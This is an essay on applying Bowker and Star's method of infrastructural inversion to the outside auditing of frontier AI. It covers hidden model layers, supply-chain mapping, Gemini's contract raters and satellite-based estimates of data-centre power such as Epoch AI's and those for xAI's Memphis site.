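# Infrastructural inversion as a method for auditing frontier AI from outside

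## What infrastructural inversion is and which layers of an AI system are hidden

Infrastructural inversion is a method from the sociology of technology. Researchers shift their attention from what a system visibly does to its infrastructure, meaning the equipment, standards, records and labour that it depends on and its users seldom notice. They then ask how much of the visible result this infrastructure explains. Geoffrey Bowker, a historian and sociologist of science, introduced the term in 1994. Bowker, the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and their colleagues developed the method in studies of death certificates, nursing records and biology laboratories. Others have since applied it to hospitals, oil companies and AI supply chains.

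A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, together with everything that goes into training and serving it. Its users see a text box and an answer, but not the chips, training texts, hidden instructions and hired raters behind the answer. Developers treat much of this as a trade secret. An outside auditor, here meaning anyone who examines the system but isn't on its developer's staff, has to start from traces, which are evidence of a hidden layer that reaches outsiders, such as heat, a building permit, a court filing or a pattern in the outputs. Bowker and Star had archives to read and people willing to talk, and it is unclear how much of their method works without either.

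### Infrastructure as a relation

In everyday speech infrastructure means pipes, rails and cables. Star and Ruhleder (1996), in *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure*, proposed a different test. They held that nothing is infrastructure in itself and that a thing becomes infrastructure in relation to what people do with it, which is why they asked "when" rather than "what" is an infrastructure. A cook treats the household water system as a working part of making dinner. To a plumber the same pipes are the job, and a city planner handles them as a variable in an equation. Star and Ruhleder went on to list eight properties:

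- Embeddedness: infrastructure sits inside other structures, technologies and social arrangements.
- Transparency: people can use it without assembling or reinventing it for each task.
- Reach or scope: it extends beyond one event or one site, in space or in time.
- Learned as part of membership: members of a group take it for granted, while newcomers meet it as something they have to learn.
- Links with conventions of practice: habits shape it and it shapes habits, as when typists learned the QWERTY layout and computer keyboards inherited its limits.
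- Embodiment of standards: it connects to other tools in a standardised way.
- An installed base: new systems grow on old ones, as optical fibre runs along old railway lines.
- Visibility upon breakdown: people notice it when the server goes down or the bridge washes out.

Star and Ruhleder drew the list from their fieldwork in the early 1990s on the Worm Community System, a digital library and publishing tool for some 1,400 biologists who study a tiny nematode. Most of the biologists they interviewed liked the software and found it easy to use, so anyone evaluating the program alone would have predicted success, but most had not signed on. The reasons lay largely outside the program. Many laboratories used computers only for email, word processing and slides for talks, and one "computer person", often a student, looked after the machines. Researchers were also discovering the early web.

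Hesmondhalgh (2022), in *The Infrastructural Turn in Media and Internet Research*, draws on an earlier critique by Frederiksen and Schmidt and calls the definition incoherent, because the plumber and the planner both know that the water supply is infrastructure, just as a chair remains a chair when nobody is sitting on it. Hesmondhalgh adds that several of the eight properties are so general that they could also describe "organization" or "culture". Both objections are reasonable criticisms of the wording, but it is still useful to ask for whom a thing is in the background. The program that assigns a chatbot's incoming questions to one model or another is part of the daily work of the engineer who maintains it, but most users have never heard of it.

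### Bowker's inversion

Bowker's example in 1994 was the rise in life expectancy in the nineteenth century. *Infrastructuring and Participatory Design* (Simonsen, Karasti and Hertzum, 2020) recounts that people generally credited better scientific knowledge, whereas Bowker found the major causes in the production and consumption of food and in improved sewers. His explanation brings infrastructure from the background to the foreground. An article reposted by the history site Bunk quotes David Jones, a medical historian at Harvard, as saying that most people credit medical advances but most historians would not. The timing supports the historians, because life expectancy rose most steeply from the late 1800s to the mid-1900s, and most of the treatments that now save lives, including antibiotics, have been available only since the Second World War.

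In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) turned the idea into a definition, describing inversion as a struggle against the tendency of infrastructure to disappear. The researcher has to recognise how deeply technical networks and standards depend on politics and the making of knowledge, and vice versa. The researcher also gives the background "causal prominence" where other writers credit heroic individuals, social movements or culture.

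They take an illustration from the sociologist Howard Becker's book *Art Worlds*. Concerts last about three hours, and parking attendants, ticket takers, unions and theatre owners all arrange their work around that length. A composer who writes an eight-hour piece forces all of them to rearrange it, and the difficulty of doing so keeps such pieces rare. Becker's explanation includes practical arrangements such as parking, which someone who looked only at taste or the limits of human attention would miss.

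Lists of codes and technical specifications are dull to read, but Hesmondhalgh recounts that Star's *The Ethnography of Infrastructure* (1999) urged researchers to study "boring things" such as wires, settings and engineering standards. Bowker and Star offer four themes to help with such material.

The first is ubiquity. Standards and categories are everywhere and depend on one another; even a handwritten letter involves standard sizes for paper, envelopes and stamps. A relative in the airline business once told Becker that desk clerks call angry customers "irates". During a later dispute with the airline, Becker phoned, calmly said he was an irate, and asked for help with a ticket. The startled clerk asked how he knew the word, and the call went smoothly from there. The leaked term had let an outsider see and use a category that the airline kept for its own staff.

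Their second theme is that classifications are material as well as symbolic. They exist as paper forms, plugs and lines of code, and a programmer who follows the conventions of a language also depends on the frequency of the current in the wall socket. The third, the indeterminacy of the past, is that later categories can change earlier records. Once physicians had the category of AIDS, they could suspect it in patients who had died before anyone named it. Records also preserve only some people's voices.

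The fourth is practical politics, in which somebody decides what the categories will be and what they will leave out. The original International Classification of Diseases, the list that governments use to record causes of death, had about 200 entries because that was the most that would fit on the census sheets of the time. At one health insurer, doctors wanted fine categories so that they could bill each procedure separately, while administrators and data-entry staff wanted coarse ones. Outsiders saw only the forms and a codebook, not the dispute. Bowker and Star do not assume that exposure is always welcome. Nurses who set out to classify their own work wanted recognition for it, but knew that hospital managers could use the same list to watch them and cut costs.

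### Inversion by analysts, by accident and by design

Infrastructural inversion began as a way for researchers to study other people's systems. Simonsen and colleagues call this original form conceptual-analytic and describe two later forms. In the original, the researcher studies an infrastructure that is working well and draws attention to the routines that keep it running smoothly.

The form that Simonsen and colleagues call empirical-ethnographic starts with the people who depend on the system or maintain it. It often follows a breakdown, a failure that makes normally unnoticed infrastructure visible. They cite a case from Bossen and Markussen in which the upgrade of an electronic medication module went wrong, revealing the work that staff and their tools had been doing to keep cooperation going. The researchers studied what the failure had already forced staff to notice. Maintenance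 workers trace hidden connections as part of their job, so they can notice them without a breakdown.

In the generative-designerly form, people invert a system to change it. Simonsen and colleagues worked with clinicians at a 250-bed Danish hospital where patients were supposed to fast for six hours before surgery but often fasted longer. They planned to show each patient's fasting time on the hospital's electronic whiteboards. To do that, the staff had to settle when fasting starts and who records it, and those questions led them across departments to regional standards and the national accreditation system. The researchers ruled out provoking breakdowns on purpose because that might have harmed patients.

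Outside auditors of AI mostly practise the analyst's form of inversion, and they depend on luck for large breakdowns. Unlike the Danish researchers, they can send a chatbot thousands of odd requests in the hope of exposing some hidden part, with little risk to anyone. They mostly can't use redesign unless a regulator or the company invites them in.

### Conspicuous infrastructure

In *The Politics and Poetics of Infrastructure*, the anthropologist Larkin (2013) calls the premise that infrastructure stays invisible until it breaks "a partial truth" and, as a description of infrastructure in general, "flatly untenable". Infrastructure ranges from the invisible to the grandly spectacular. Mongolians knew electricity as "Lenin's light". In one Mumbai slum, residents named their two water pipes after the political parties whose politicians had supplied them. When Indonesia launched a satellite,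 President Suharto pressed a button set among the jewels of a ceremonial dagger.

Larkin's evidence is strong, but the method can be corrected to account for it. Some of the visible infrastructure in Larkin's examples does not do what it appears to do. Lea and Pholeros, whose work Larkin cites, found Aboriginal housing in Australia with pipes that led to no sewer. The pipes still counted towards budgets and reports. An inspector would have had to follow a pipe to its end to discover the fault, and one who only counted pipes would have recorded a success. AI data centres call for the same caution. Companies announce their cost and power capacity, but outsiders cannot tell from the announcement how many of the chips are training a new model and how many are serving existing models to customers. An audit is therefore more useful if it establishes who can see each part of the infrastructure and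 who benefits from what is visible.

### One model from training to a user's answer

An answer from a frontier AI system depends on three layers, which are easiest to tell apart by following a single model through them.

Work starts in the data layer, which consists of the texts, images, human ratings and machine-generated examples that the model learns from, and the ways its developer collects and filters them. Engineers gather web pages, books, computer code and licensed archives. Software removes duplicates, spam and anything a scoring program rates as poor. Each cut-off score is a classification of the kind Bowker and Star study, because somebody chose which writing counts as good. Later, hired raters write sample answers or pick the better of two, and older models produce further examples and grade them.

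The compute layer consists of the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run the model, and of the way the company divides them among tasks. In training, thousands of chips work for weeks or months to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that turn an input into an output, so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment of text. Engineers call such a fragment a token. They count the work in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a common rule of thumb for text models is

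training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The formula links two layers, since an outsider who knows any two of its three quantities can estimate the third. If a model uses only a fraction of its parameters on each token, only that fraction counts. The formula also leaves out failed runs and experiments, which can use many chips. During training, the engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and at the end they choose one to release.

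The deployment layer sits between the trained model and its user and includes hidden instructions, routing, filters and serving software. A user types a question into an app, and the app passes it to an API endpoint, an address where software sends requests and receives a model's outputs. Routing software may choose among several models or settings. The server adds a system prompt (instructions from the operator that the user usually does not see) before the question, and it may also add search results or notes from earlier conversations. The serving software runs the model, sometimes in a compressed version whose parameters are stored with fewer digits, and picks each token partly by chance. Filters may check the question, the answer or both before anything appears on the screen.

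Suppose a user gets a worse answer than they got last week. The company may have switched to another checkpoint or edited the system prompt. The router may have sent the question to a smaller model, compression may have made the model less accurate, or a server may have a fault. The difference may also be chance. The user can't tell these causes apart. Standards make this harder because many companies accept requests in the same format. This lets customers switch models easily, but it also means that an endpoint looks the same when the model behind it changes.

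### What insiders overlook and what companies withhold

Star and Ruhleder wrote about things that people stop noticing because they work. A frontier AI system has many such parts, as well as parts that a company hides on purpose, and the two call for different kinds of inquiry.

Jenna Burrell's article *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016) separates three forms of opacity in systems such as spam filters and credit scoring. The first is intentional secrecy by a corporation or a state. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people cannot read code. The third arises from machine learning itself and the scale at which it is useful. With frontier models, this third form means that an engineer who has every parameter still cannot tell from them why the model gave a particular answer. Burrell's scheme does not include what insiders take for granted, which they have the access and skill to examine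 but no longer do.

Outsiders are better placed to notice what insiders overlook out of habit. Star and Ruhleder observe that newcomers meet infrastructure as an object to learn about, and a newcomer's naive questions can bring up things that no member of the group would think to mention. Bowker and Star warn researchers against simply following insiders around. They write that if they had only accompanied the doctors who revise the disease classification in Geneva, they would have shared the doctors' blindness to every other way of classifying illness. But outsiders are at a disadvantage when a company keeps something secret, and clever questions don't help much. Getting past secrecy takes a law, a lawsuit, a leak, a measurement from outside, or the company's consent.

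In practice the two overlap, often to the auditor's benefit. Even a company that guards what it knows to be valuable is careless with what it finds dull, so a good deal of evidence about secret layers gets out through job advertisements, planning applications and error messages. *The New Knowledge Economy and Science and Technology Policy* (Bowker, 2004) gives another reason to expect such leaks: designers try to make infrastructure invisible, but they leave "pointers" so that somebody can find it again when it needs repair. Version labels and status pages serve that purpose in AI systems. The overlap can also hurt the auditor, because a court order for records of how a filter's cut-off was set will turn up nothing if the engineers thought it too ordinary to write down.

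### The access Bowker and Star had

To study the disease classification, Bowker and Star read the archives of the World Health Organization and its predecessors, including the League of Nations, in Geneva. For the chapters on nursing, they attended meetings of the group building a classification of nursing work and interviewed many of the nurses. Star and Ruhleder had even closer access. They belonged to the project team of the Worm Community System, visited 25 laboratories, interviewed and observed more than 100 biologists, and passed suggestions to the designers. The nearest equivalent in AI is an embedded assessor, an outside auditor who works inside a developer with agreed access to staff and internal systems.

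Their subjects also had reasons to cooperate. The nurses wanted hospitals to recognise their work, and the biologists hoped the new system would preserve a friendly community that was growing fast. A company that sells a frontier model has commercial reasons to say as little as it can.

Even so, the archives were incomplete. *The History of Information Infrastructures* (Bowker, 1996) reports that officials destroyed the records of the negotiations each time they finished a new edition of the disease classification, roughly every ten years, though the 1999 book mentions that some records survived in official hands and in participants' file cabinets. Bowker therefore reconstructed the history from the list itself. Successive committees had changed as little as possible to keep statistics from different decades comparable, so old decisions stayed in the list long after the reasons for them had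 disappeared from the files. Bowker's position here is the closest in the founding texts to an auditor's, but he had an advantage over anyone who studies a closed AI model, because every edition of the list was in print. Developers of closed models do not publish their checkpoints, and once a company retires a model, outsiders can no longer query it.

Bowker's *Science on the Run* (1994) also deals with corporate secrecy. It follows the oil-surveying company Schlumberger from 1920 to 1940, and a review by Spinuzzi (2004) mentions the book's account of patent battles, deception and espionage. The book appeared more than fifty years after the period it covers, and much of what a company guards loses its commercial value in that time. An auditor who wants to know whether a model now in use is safe cannot wait that long.

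### What an inversion has to show

An infrastructural inversion involves a causal claim. Bowker argued that in the nineteenth century, sewers and food produced health gains for which medicine received the credit. The existence of sewers alone doesn't prove this. The claim needs support, such as the argument from timing, and has to be weighed against other explanations. For example, households also changed how they handled food and hygiene as they learned about germs. If those changes account for much of the gain, science deserves part of the credit.

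One of Bowker's examples offers stronger evidence, because one piece of the background was changed and the visible result changed with it. In 1927 the Dutch state, worried that doctors were concealing embarrassing causes of death, introduced a privacy rule that let them give the family a respectable diagnosis and send the true one, without a name, to the statistical service. Recorded deaths in Amsterdam from syphilis, suicide and several other causes rose considerably, while deaths under some of the more presentable headings fell. A syphilis epidemic could have coincided with the new rule, but it is far more likely that the rule caused the change.

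Researchers in the tradition have seldom held themselves to that standard. Hesmondhalgh complains that writers on infrastructure call things fundamental without exploring whether they have causal consequences, and often frustrate readers who want to know what effects an infrastructure has. The complaint applies equally to AI. A satellite photograph of a data centre or a copy of a system prompt can reveal a layer without helping to explain the model's behaviour.

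How far an auditor can go beyond that depends on the layer. The system prompt is the easiest to test if the auditor can also reach the model without it, because they can ask the same questions both ways and compare the answers. The matching test for training data is to remove some texts and train the model again, which outsiders can afford only with small models. Compute is harder still to test. The number of chips limits what a company can build, but it rarely explains any particular answer because the same chips could produce many different models.

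The four questions below apply to each attempt to see into a frontier AI system from outside. Each comes with a sample answer from the 200-entry disease classification.

1. What trace reached outsiders? For the classification it was the printed list, which anyone could count.
2. What did they infer from the trace, and with what assumptions? Bowker and Star concluded that the size of the paper had set the number of diseases, which assumes that the compilers would otherwise have listed more.
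3. What could check the inference? A surviving census sheet would do, as would a later edition from a time when the sheets no longer mattered.
4. Does the hidden layer explain the behaviour that people see? The sheet explains why an early table of deaths leaves out so many diseases. It does not explain which 200 the compilers kept.

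## Mapping the AI supply chain from public documents

A company that keeps its training methods secret still has to buy chips, hire people and file reports. Researchers have used the documents these activities produce, along with interviews and journalism, to map the supply chains of AI products. These maps are the most direct application of infrastructural inversion to AI so far. They cover far more than the layers of a single model, ranging from mines to rubbish dumps.

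### One smart speaker

*Anatomy of an AI System* (Crawford and Joler, 2018) traces a single Amazon Echo, a speaker that answers voice commands, from the mining of its metals to the dump. It consists of one very large diagram and an essay in 21 parts. The diagram shows miners, smelters, component makers, assembly workers, undersea cables and the Echo's owner. Amazon keeps the owner's spoken commands and uses them to improve Alexa, the software behind the speaker, so Crawford and Joler count the owner as an unpaid worker as well as a customer.

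Much of this came from material anyone could look up. The essay's notes cite an Amazon advertisement, Amnesty International's investigation of cobalt mines in the Congo, newspaper articles, a book on the trade in rare metals, and reports by Intel, Philips and Dell about their suppliers.

The diagram also compares incomes. Amnesty had found miners earning about a dollar a day, while Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, made an average of $275 million a day in early 2018. A child in a Congolese mine would need more than 700,000 years to earn what Bezos made in one day. The arithmetic is right, but Amnesty's report covered cobalt for the batteries of 16 multinational brands, so it is good evidence about the electronics industry and doesn't show that cobalt from any given mine went into an Echo.

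Even the manufacturers struggle to make that kind of connection. Intel, with more than 19,000 suppliers in over 100 countries, needed more than four years to establish that its processors contained no tantalum from the Congo. Dell reported that smelters often mix new ore with recycled metal, which makes it almost impossible to tell where the metal came from. Nobody along the chain knows the answer, so this is a different obstacle from a trade secret. Crawford and Joler accept that they could only begin to show the system. They call its true scale "too obscured by intellectual property law" and too complex to grasp in full.

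### From one product to the whole industry

Seven years later, *Towards a sociotechnical ecology of artificial intelligence* (Domínguez Hernández, Perini and colleagues, 2025) used infrastructural inversion, by name, to trace who takes part in making AI, how those actors depend on one another, and which older arrangements still shape what they do. It describes a "sociotechnical ecology", a web of actors, practices and very unequal flows of resources that crosses national borders. It concludes that new AI models are less of a break with the past than they look, because companies build them on existing infrastructure and established market relations. Star and Ruhleder had made a similar point with optical fibre and railway lines. The paper's argument concerns patterns across the industry, so evidence for any particular link has to come from closer studies of companies and places.

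Domínguez Hernández and colleagues draw four proposals from their analysis, the first of which is to decentralise AI infrastructure. *The politics of artificial intelligence supply chains* (Muldoon, Valdivia and Badger, 2025) collects figures that show how concentrated that infrastructure is. NVIDIA has an estimated 80 to 95 per cent of the market for top-end AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 per cent of AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold two thirds of the cloud computing capacity needed to train advanced models.

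Their second proposal is environmental and "epistemic" justice, through governance that allows for more than one way of understanding the world. Protests in Chile against data centres and lithium mining suggest what that could involve. In *An elemental ethics for artificial intelligence*, Lehuedé describes local activists for whom water is part of how they live as well as a resource they own. Paying them for the water used would not answer their objection.

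The other two proposals are to govern data and data work across borders, and to strengthen international coordination, participation and solidarity. Data work means jobs such as labelling images or rating a chatbot's answers. An article from the Social Science Research Council notes that national laws and global AI governance largely leave out data workers' pay, conditions and organising rights.

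The proposals need different amounts of evidence. Market shares are enough to show that a few companies dominate the supply of chips. But anyone enforcing a rule on data work would have to know the contractor, the client and the country. Muldoon and colleagues report that many organisations in the chain treat the identity of their suppliers as a strategic secret.

### Minerals, chips and water

Muldoon and colleagues chose to map OpenAI's ChatGPT, partly because more material exists about it than about other AI systems. The choice is sensible, but it makes the map most detailed where journalists, investors and regulators have already looked. The researchers add that a Chinese developer's supply chain would look very different, with data workers inside China and other suppliers for key parts.

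Public documents cover the hardware fairly well. OpenAI uses NVIDIA's chips, and NVIDIA reports that it hires other companies for every stage of manufacturing. *The supply chain capitalism of AI* (Valdivia, 2024) traces the supply chain back to metals using NVIDIA's conflict minerals report, a disclosure US lawmakers introduced to learn which companies buy metals that might finance armed groups in and around the Congo. According to Valdivia, the report shows that NVIDIA obtained gold, tantalum, tin and tungsten from 259 companies on six continents, including tungsten from Brazil, gold from Colombia and tantalum from Kazakhstan. Such a list can't link a shipment of metal to a model of chip, let alone to the chips that OpenAI uses. The number of chips OpenAI uses is also uncertain, since the figure Muldoon and colleagues give, 30,000 NVIDIA processors to run ChatGPT, is a research firm's estimate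 from 2023.

Valdivia also spent three months doing fieldwork in Mexico. The region of Querétaro suffers severe droughts, and at the time had 10 working data centres and plans for 18 more. At a protest in the regional capital in October 2023, Valdivia met Juan, a man from the Indigenous community of Maconí, about 150 kilometres away. Juan described travelling four hours a day to fetch water.

Juan explained the shortage by saying that the well had dried up, there had been no rain that year or the year before, and a mine had used up the water. Valdivia's analysis adds the link to data centres, which use drinking water around the capital, where it is already scarce. The capital's industrial parks could in future draw on Maconí's supply. Only some of the planned data centres are for AI. The testimony is strong evidence that people lack water in a region where a water-intensive industry is expanding,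 but much weaker evidence that the industry caused the shortage. Finding out how much it contributes would require measurements of particular data centres.

### From Gemini to the people who rate it

Data work leaves fewer official documents than chips do, so outsiders depend more on what the workers tell them. Nemer and Sobral (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as heteromation*, call these workers AI's "human infrastructure". One of the better documented cases links Gemini, Google's family of AI models, to GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi.

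Google's internal guidelines are part of the evidence that GlobalLogic's contractors rate Gemini's answers. The news site TechCrunch saw the guidelines in December 2024, and Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relays the details. The old guidelines had raters skip a question if they lacked "critical expertise" in a subject such as coding or mathematics. According to Engadget's summary, the new ones required them to rate the parts they understood and add a note that they lacked expertise in the subject. They were allowed to skip a question only if a lot of information was missing or if the content was harmful and required special consent forms.

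Named workers have given their own accounts of the job. Fraizer (2025) interviewed Ricardo Levario for *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*. Levario, a former schoolteacher, joined GlobalLogic in May 2023 as one of its first 25 "super raters". He graded and rewrote AI answers and drafted detailed instructions for training Google's products. Rachael Sawyer, a subcontractor, helped train Google's AI to filter out hateful and violent material and received a waiver warning that the work could harm mental health.

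GlobalLogic declined to comment. Google told The Nation, which published Fraizer's article, that the workers "are employees of Hitachi, not Alphabet" (Google's parent company). It told Fortune (2025) that it audits its suppliers against a code of conduct. Google's replies dispute who employs the raters but not what they do, so they are useful confirmation of the work from a company with no wish to help.

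The total number of raters across all of Google's contractors isn't public. GlobalLogic had about 1,400 raters on its Google contract in May 2025, down from 1,800 in January. Shannon Wait, an organiser with the Alphabet Workers Union, estimates that the total may be as high as 12,000.

Both sides have an interest in how the work is portrayed. Levario was organising for the union, and GlobalLogic fired him in February 2025, hours after its head of human resources had answered his whistleblower complaint. But his account of the work fits the guidelines that TechCrunch saw independently. On the dispute, The Nation heard a recording in which a manager told staff that pay and days off were not suitable topics at work. Giving such testimony is risky. Another super rater, Michael Bailey, recorded his disciplinary meeting and shared the audio in a private union chat. A manager gained access to the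 chat, and Bailey lost his job too.

Workers also can't testify to what their employer has kept from them. *Forces of Neural Production* (Ferrari, 2022) describes Project Maven, a US military programme for which Google hired an outsourcing company to label satellite images. An executive of that company later admitted that the workers had not known they were working for Google or the military, and that this was not unusual.

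The raters at GlobalLogic knew the client, but the evidence doesn't connect their ratings to Gemini's behaviour. In response to the December 2024 story, Google said that contractors' ratings do not directly affect its algorithms. Google and Levario could both be right, since Google could use the scores to measure a model and the rewritten answers to train it. Outsiders don't know how much either influenced any checkpoint Google released.

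Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* raises the concern that medical answers might get worse if people without medical knowledge have to judge them under the new guidelines. An outsider could try to test this by comparing saved answers from before and after the change, as Bowker and Star did with Dutch death records. But any difference could have come from Gemini 2.0, which Google previewed the same month the guidelines came to light. Outsiders also don't know when, or whether, ratings under the new guidelines influenced a later model.

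### Accountability without explaining outputs

The supply-chain maps seldom explain a model's visible behaviour in the way that Bowker's account of sewers explains life expectancy. The origin of NVIDIA's tantalum does not affect what ChatGPT tells someone about a tax return. Raters may well influence answers, but no outsider can trace a particular answer to a particular rater.

The mapmakers would probably reply that they never set out to explain a model's outputs, and that a miner's wage or a dry well matters regardless of them. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026), which draws on Valdivia, treats infrastructure as a source of power that determines who can develop frontier AI and who has to accept other people's rules. *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (Vertesi, boyd and colleagues, 2026) argues that the people who fund and build AI benefit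 from "decoys" that occupy scholars, journalists and the public while networks of wealth and power grow. On that view, demanding that every map explain a model's answers could itself be a distraction.

A dispute over another group of Google contractors supports the reply. These writers and designers work through the outsourcing firm Accenture, and Fortune (2023) reported that their jobs had included improving answers in Google's search engine and chatbot. In April 2026 the US National Labor Relations Board ruled that Google and Accenture Flex must bargain with the workers' union as joint employers (Bloomberg Law, *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling*, 2026). Google and the union have since taken the ruling to different federal appeals courts (Bloomberg Law, *Google Tries for Circuit Lottery Win in NLRB Joint Employer Case*, 2026). Whether Google is a joint employer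 depends on its control over the workers' conditions, so the union did not need to prove that anyone's edit had changed a chatbot's answer.

So the reply holds for pay and working conditions. It is less convincing for environmental harm, because blaming data centres for the shortage in Maconí is also a causal claim. Critics can reasonably set outputs aside, but they still have to show that the infrastructure caused the harm.

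The reply also offers little to someone who wants to know whether Gemini's medical answers are safe to rely on. That person cares about the raters' qualifications because they may affect the answers. For this question, the map is mainly useful as a guide to further inquiry. It gives the name of a contractor, the text of a rule and the month the change became public. A regulator with the power to demand documents could start by asking Google which versions of Gemini those ratings helped to train or test.

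## Measuring data centres with satellite images, heat and permits

The supply-chain maps identify the companies that make AI chips, but their figures for how many chips a developer runs are little more than guesses. The buildings that house the chips offer better evidence. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which operators usually remove with rows of large outdoor fans. Anyone with a sharp enough picture can count the fans, and often the generators too. A research institute has used such pictures to estimate how many chips the largest AI data centres hold. In Memphis, environmental lawyers used them to count the gas turbines a data centre was running.

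### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI announced its public database of large AI data centres in November 2025, in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. The database covered 86 sites by September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and now lists 99, with a combined power capacity of 20.4 gigawatts (GW), nearly twice New York City's peak demand. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that on 3 December 2026 the database included 46 per cent of the AI computing power in use worldwide, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent.

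The first step is to find the site, because company announcements, news reports and social media posts often give only a town or county. For example, after reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land, found some likely buildings and compared them with a known Amazon data centre in Indiana. Warehouses and factories can look like data centres from above, so the researchers look for a combination of cooling equipment, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation.

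The researchers next work out what is on the site and when it arrived. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are frequent enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were finished, but too coarse to show a fan. To see the fans, the researchers buy commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.

Air quality permits fill some of the gaps. A data centre normally needs one because its backup generators burn diesel, and the application gives the number and capacity of the generators. It may also include blueprints and the owner's name. Companies often install enough backup power to run the whole site, so the generators' capacity roughly indicates the site's size, but the largest AI data centres increasingly have much less backup power than that. Company statements are a third source. For example, Crusoe, which built the data centre that OpenAI uses in Abilene,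 Texas, published the site's power capacity and number of chips in a 2024 report.

To get from fans to power, Epoch AI uses a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model takes the type of unit, the number and width of its fans and the floor space it covers, and predicts how much heat the unit can remove. Then

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

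IT power is the electricity that goes to the computers. The division is needed because the cooling system also removes heat from power supplies and lights.

One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Under the model, their total cooling capacity is 210.5 megawatts (MW). Epoch assumes that, for a company like Google, the whole site's peak power is 1.2 times its IT power. The cooling capacity should fall between the IT power and the total peak power, so the building's IT power would be between about 175 and 210 MW.

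The last step is from power to chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for servers and networking).

For chips not made by NVIDIA, Epoch sets the overhead at 1.74. If each chip in the Omaha building were rated at 1 kilowatt (kW), 175 MW would run about 100,000 of them. The researchers usually have to infer which chips are inside from estimates of what each company has bought, and they assume that chips go into service about three months after their sale. To compare sites, they convert the result into H100-equivalents, the number of NVIDIA H100 chips that could do as many operations per second.

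The computing capacity a data centre gets from its power depends heavily on the type of chip. Epoch AI puts xAI's Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis at 946 MW and 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives a site in Inner Mongolia 170 MW, nearly a fifth as much power, but only 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 per cent of the computing capacity. An estimate based on power alone would considerably overstate the Chinese site's capacity.

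To judge whether a building is in use, the researchers look for coloured smears over the fans, which appear when the blades are turning, and for water vapour above the cooling towers. In March 2026 one building at Horinger had its towers but no visible vapour, and a crane still stood over it. They didn't count it as operational until May, when the fans were moving and cars were parked in front. Satellite images can't show whether the racks inside are full, so the researchers rely on a reported occupancy rate of about 76 per cent for the area.

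### How far off the estimates could be

Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a site's true cooling capacity could be half or double the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Epoch AI has found smaller errors in practice. In the two cases where it obtained the true capacity, the model was almost exactly right. One was Omaha, where a permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, equivalent to about 212 MW. In other cases Epoch had only an indirect figure for comparison, such as IT power calculated from a chip count, and the model's estimates ranged from 77 to 118 per cent of that figure.

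That record is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the researchers adjusted the model to fit the reference data after first finding larger errors. They estimate more cautiously that four out of five estimates of IT power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. A building listed at 100 MW would then probably have between 71 and 140 MW of IT power.

The best test of this method would be to compare an estimate Epoch had already published with the real number the company later disclosed. Epoch does describe one mistake, at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, where its researchers mistook the cooling equipment for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. They later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. The error was easy to notice because the estimate was so far off, but a figure 30 per cent too high would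 not have raised suspicion.

Using several kinds of evidence helps to catch the less obvious errors. A permit can be out of date and an estimate from an image has wide error bars, but the two are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. For Abilene, the researchers had six estimates of the total power of each building, some from direct reports and others from their own models. These ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and they settled on 147 MW.

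Other analysts sometimes disagree with Epoch's results. *Data Centers 2026*, by datacenterrichness, notes that Epoch listed Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the first to reach 1 GW, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement, because SemiAnalysis sells its model rather than publishing it. Epoch publishes its formulas and its calculations for individual sites, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that the published method lacks detailed instructions for reading the images. Another team could therefore follow the arithmetic but count the fans differently.

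### Thirty-five turbines in Memphis

Colossus 2 is near an older xAI data centre, now called Colossus 1. In June 2024 Memphis's Chamber of Commerce announced that xAI would build the "world's largest supercomputer" in the city to train its chatbot, Grok. *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI* is the Southern Environmental Law Center's own timeline of what followed. Residents soon reported gas turbines on the site. On 1 August the Center's lawyers asked the county health department for any permits it had on file, and it had none.

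In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines. Aerial photographs taken that March showed 35, according to the NAACP's *Elon Musk's xAI threatened with lawsuit over air pollution* (2025), a statement by the civil rights organisation that the lawyers represent. The photographs became public in April. "There are 35, but there are only 15 that are on," said Memphis's mayor, Paul Young, who had been in contact with the company. He said the others were in storage.

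An ordinary photograph can't show whether a turbine is running, so the lawyers arranged a second flight with a thermal camera. It found 33 turbines giving off significant heat, according to e-mc2.gr's *Elon Musk's xAI accused of pollution over Memphis supercomputer*, which reposts a Guardian report. The flight captured only one moment, so it can't rule out that xAI had started another 18 turbines in the two weeks or so since the mayor spoke, but it is much more likely that his figure was wrong when he gave it. His figure matched the number in the permit application, which was the number xAI wanted permission to run in the long term.

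The county approved the permit for 15 turbines on 2 July 2025. Images showed 24 on the site at about that time, according to *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines*. The Southern Environmental Law Center says that xAI removed all the unpermitted turbines after the NAACP gave notice in June that it intended to sue. A local pollution board dismissed the group's appeal against the permit as moot that December.

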